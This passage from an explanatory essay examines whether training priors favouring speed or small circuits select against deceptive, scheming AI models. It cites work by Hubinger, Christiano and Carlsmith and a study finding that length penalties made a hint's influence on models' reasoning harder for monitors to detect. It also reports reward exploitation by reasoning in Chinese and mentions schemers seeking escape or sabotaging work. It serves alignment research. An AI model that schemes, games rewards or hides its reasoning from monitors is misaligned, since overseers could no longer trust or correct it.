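| Fast deceptive | Slightly longer than the honest one | Slightly longer than the honest one |
| Simple deceptive | Shortest | Longest |

Both priors favour the honest program over the fast deceptive one, though only slightly. One prior favours the honest program over the simple deceptive one and the other does the reverse, so the outcome depends on how much description length a unit of time is worth. The essay argues that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates. Its author admits this intuition is vague.

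The essay also proposes that developers train a model with very little computation per answer at first, and raise the limit only until the model performs well. The honest program should succeed first, because the simple deceptive one would need more computation than the limit allows.

The argument is weaker if a model can store the conclusion that it should do well in training, because the only extra computation is then looking that conclusion up. But Carlsmith points out that training might then keep the stored conclusion and lose the goal that led to it. The anonymous essayist also acknowledges that a model could become deceptive early in training, for reasons unrelated to either prior, and then resist further changes.

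### A strong speed penalty can select a lookup table

Hubinger is more sceptical, because a strong enough speed penalty selects a lookup table that memorises the training data and fails on anything new. Weaker penalties can cause similar failures. His example is a program that models spheres bouncing in a box. If most spheres collide only with close neighbours during training, the fastest program checks only nearby pairs and fails once the spheres mix. A simplicity prior instead favours the general rule for any two spheres.

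Adding a simplicity prior avoids the lookup table but brings back the advantage of simple deceptive programs. The argument then depends on the right balance between the two priors, and Hubinger sees no reliable way to find it. A prior on circuit size has a built-in balance, because the number of gates is also a kind of description length, but he knows of no strong reason to think that this balance does or doesn't rule out deception.

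The lookup-table objection depends on the type of machine assumed. A commenter on Hubinger's essay points out that the depth of a circuit that reads a table grows with the logarithm of the number of rows. A table for the parity of 16 bits has 2^16 rows, so that logarithm is 16. The balanced tree has a depth of 4, so a prior on circuit depth would favour the tree.

### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

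Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, posed a cleaner version of the question in *Open question* (2018). He asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a reasoner with its own goal, which performs well only because that serves its goal. He suspected not, because if part of a circuit works out whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could leave that part out and just predict well.

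Christiano had no proof and saw a serious obstacle to finding one. The natural proof would show how to build a smaller circuit from any deceptive one. But the deceptive circuit might scramble its parts as thoroughly as encryption does, and then no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit. He also thought the question mattered mainly for theory, since almost all realistic learning methods have a strong simplicity prior.

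Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive after all. His construction has three steps:

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit with a given average score does not store a solution to each one. Instead, it contains a learning procedure, which searches for a good policy for the task at hand and then runs that policy.
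2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine the tasks into a single task that begins by drawing one of them at random. The required score is the same average as before, so the same circuit is still the smallest, and it is deceptive on some inputs.

The construction is based on the idea that searching for the fastest policy takes longer than searching for one that is easy to specify. A quick search therefore tends to find easily specified policies, which may be deceptive. A preference for small circuits therefore need not carry over to whatever a circuit learns while it runs.

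The proof depends mostly on its first two steps, which are assumptions. One commenter noted that it uses no property of deception, so any other property could take deception's place in step 2. Another asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy at all, because a circuit with the right policy already built in would skip the search, just as Christiano's circuit skips the question. Hubinger answered that a table of solutions grows with every new task, so with enough tasks it becomes larger than a learning procedure, which does not grow. The commenter still expected a collection of good heuristics to be smaller than a search.

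Even if the assumptions hold, the result shows only that some task of this kind exists. It refutes the claim that small circuits are always safe, but it doesn't show that they are usually deceptive. Hubinger concludes that penalising computation can't be the whole solution, though it might be part of one.

### How large would the extra cost be?

Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a model with 1,000 layers that performs just under 10,000 steps in a row for each input. If deciding to scheme takes ten of those steps, and the model starts on its task only afterwards, scheming uses

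10 / 10,000 = 0.1 per cent

of the computation that could have gone into the task. On the other side, a schemer's goal could be simpler than the intended one, which would save parameters. Carlsmith puts this saving at no more than a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001 per cent. He therefore expects the speed cost to outweigh the simplicity benefit. The two figures measure different things, however, and nobody knows how much computation training would trade for a parameter.

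Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". The slowdown would be smaller if the model could do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or remember its decision from one input to the next. It would be larger if the model also had to look for chances to escape while developers monitored it and set traps, and larger still if it tried to sabotage its work. He thinks both the slowdown and the simplicity benefit could easily have less effect than unrelated choices, such as when developers stop training.

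### A transformer's running time is fixed

All these priors compare programs or circuits that can differ in size or running time, whereas training a transformer adjusts the weights of a network whose layout and running time are fixed. Training therefore does not favour a circuit for finishing early, in layer 10 of 32 for example. Critics raised this objection in 2024, in the debate over Belrose and Pope's essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. It undermines both the hope that a preference for speed will prevent scheming and the arguments for scheming that treat training as a search for the shortest program.

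Nothing else in ordinary training penalises computation either. The prediction loss depends only on the outputs, and weight decay favours a small parameter norm, which doesn't measure how much the network computes. The anonymous essay of 2022 accepts that networks run a fixed number of layers. It attributes the pressure for speed to developers, who have limited budgets and decide how much computation a model gets for each answer. But choosing between networks in this way does not make training prefer one circuit over another within the same network.

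Supporters of these priors replied that one can restrict the formal argument to algorithms of a fixed size. A more concrete reply is that circuits can compete for a limited number of layers, even though the network runs every circuit anyway. In Sanford and colleagues' task of chained lookups, a model with one layer fewer could follow roughly half as many lookups. If another computation took up a layer and had to finish before the lookups began, the model would get the longest chains wrong, and training would penalise the errors. Carlsmith's estimate relies on the same kind of competition, since he counts the steps that scheming takes away from the task. Width can have a similar effect if two circuits need the same units.

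This pressure disappears when a network has more layers or units than it needs. Some of the sorting models used a second attention layer that the task did not require. Extra computation can also run alongside the main task. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, kept a two-step route through Texas although it also had a shortcut. Both cases are evidence against a strong general preference for less computation, though neither involves a hidden goal.

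Belrose and Pope also argue from architecture that deep networks, which they describe as ensembles of shallower ones, would struggle with the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. The evidence for this is mixed. The later layers of the Llama models that Csordás and colleagues studied fit the description, but Yao and colleagues' model worked in stages, and even a shallow network can often reproduce the result of many steps. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay later granted that deception takes more computation than honesty, but added that this might be only "infinitesimal" evidence against scheming.

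### Penalties on written reasoning

Developers do penalize computation in one place, a model's written reasoning, where longer text takes more computation. Rewarding only correct answers seems to leave a lot of unnecessary text. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that longer chains of thought contain a lower share of steps that bring the model much closer to a solution. Many developers therefore include length in the reward during reinforcement learning. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys variants of this reward, some of which penalize long responses less or adjust the penalty to the model's current accuracy.

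Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three methods:

- ThinkPrune cuts off every response at a fixed length, so an answer counts only if it arrives in time. Responses that are already short enough get no further pressure.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and subtracts a penalty for each token above or below it.
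- A group penalty compares several responses to the same problem, so even short responses face pressure to get shorter.

In the group penalty, a correct response earns a bonus proportional to

0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

If three correct responses have 400, 600 and 800 tokens, they receive values of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. ThinkPrune resembles a speed prior on the slowest input, while the group penalty is closer to one on average computation.

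Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the methods to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 2,223 competition maths problems. They then took new questions, added information that could sway the answer, and checked whether another model could detect this influence from the written reasoning alone. They scored detection on a scale where higher is better.

When the added information was about a user's views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even though some wrote 70 per cent less. Scores fell further on medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. Most models lost 0.1 or less, but with L1's shortest target, 512 tokens, all three models lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The loss depended more on how far training had shortened a model's reasoning than on its final length.

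On the medical questions, the hint's influence also became harder to detect. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested wrong answer, the monitor judged that its reasoning ignored the hint in 6 per cent of cases before training and 40 per cent after training with the shortest target. In one example, the original model cited the hint as its reason, while the trained model gave a medical argument for the same wrong answer. A length penalty could likewise make the reasoning behind a hidden goal harder to see without removing the goal.

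As reasoning got shorter, it also became less useful for predicting a model's answers to related questions. This usefulness fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting, mainly because the models answered less consistently. Lewis-Lim and colleagues call it "faithfulness", but it differs from the faithfulness of a circuit.

Earlier results, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarise, are also mixed. MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising the number of words had no consistent effect on how well monitors could detect problems, although the models learned to exploit the reward by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues found in 2026 that a length penalty made reasoning harder to monitor in simple test tasks.

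Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test hidden goals. They also applied the penalties only to maths problems, so training could not select against the influences they later tested. Even if the penalties had applied to those influences, they would have covered only written tokens. A model could write fewer tokens by doing a step within its layers, which run anyway, much as DeepSeek V3 solved short chains of equations without writing out the steps.

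### An experiment that could decide the question

To find out whether training removes unnecessary computation, researchers could build some into a small transformer and see whether it survives:

1. Train the transformer on inputs that contain a main task and a chain of lookups ending in "yes" or "no". The model should do the main task only if the chain ends in "yes". Activation patching can confirm that it follows the chain first.
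2. Continue training on inputs where the chain always ends in "yes". The model can now skip the chain without making any errors, like the smaller circuit that Christiano imagined.
3. Test the model on chains that end in "no", and repeat the patching, to see whether it still follows the chain.

The researchers would repeat this with different numbers of layers. They would also need a control, because weight decay or ordinary forgetting could erase the chain for reasons unrelated to computation. The control could be a second group of models whose check has the same parameter norm but takes one layer and runs alongside the main task.

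If training favours less computation in general, the long check should disappear sooner than the short one, even in networks with many spare layers. If circuits only compete for space, that difference should appear only when the main task needs nearly all the layers. If neither effect exists, both checks should last about equally long. Another set of models could stop at an earlier layer, with a penalty for each layer used. If the long check disappears sooner only in those models, developers would have to build a speed prior into training.
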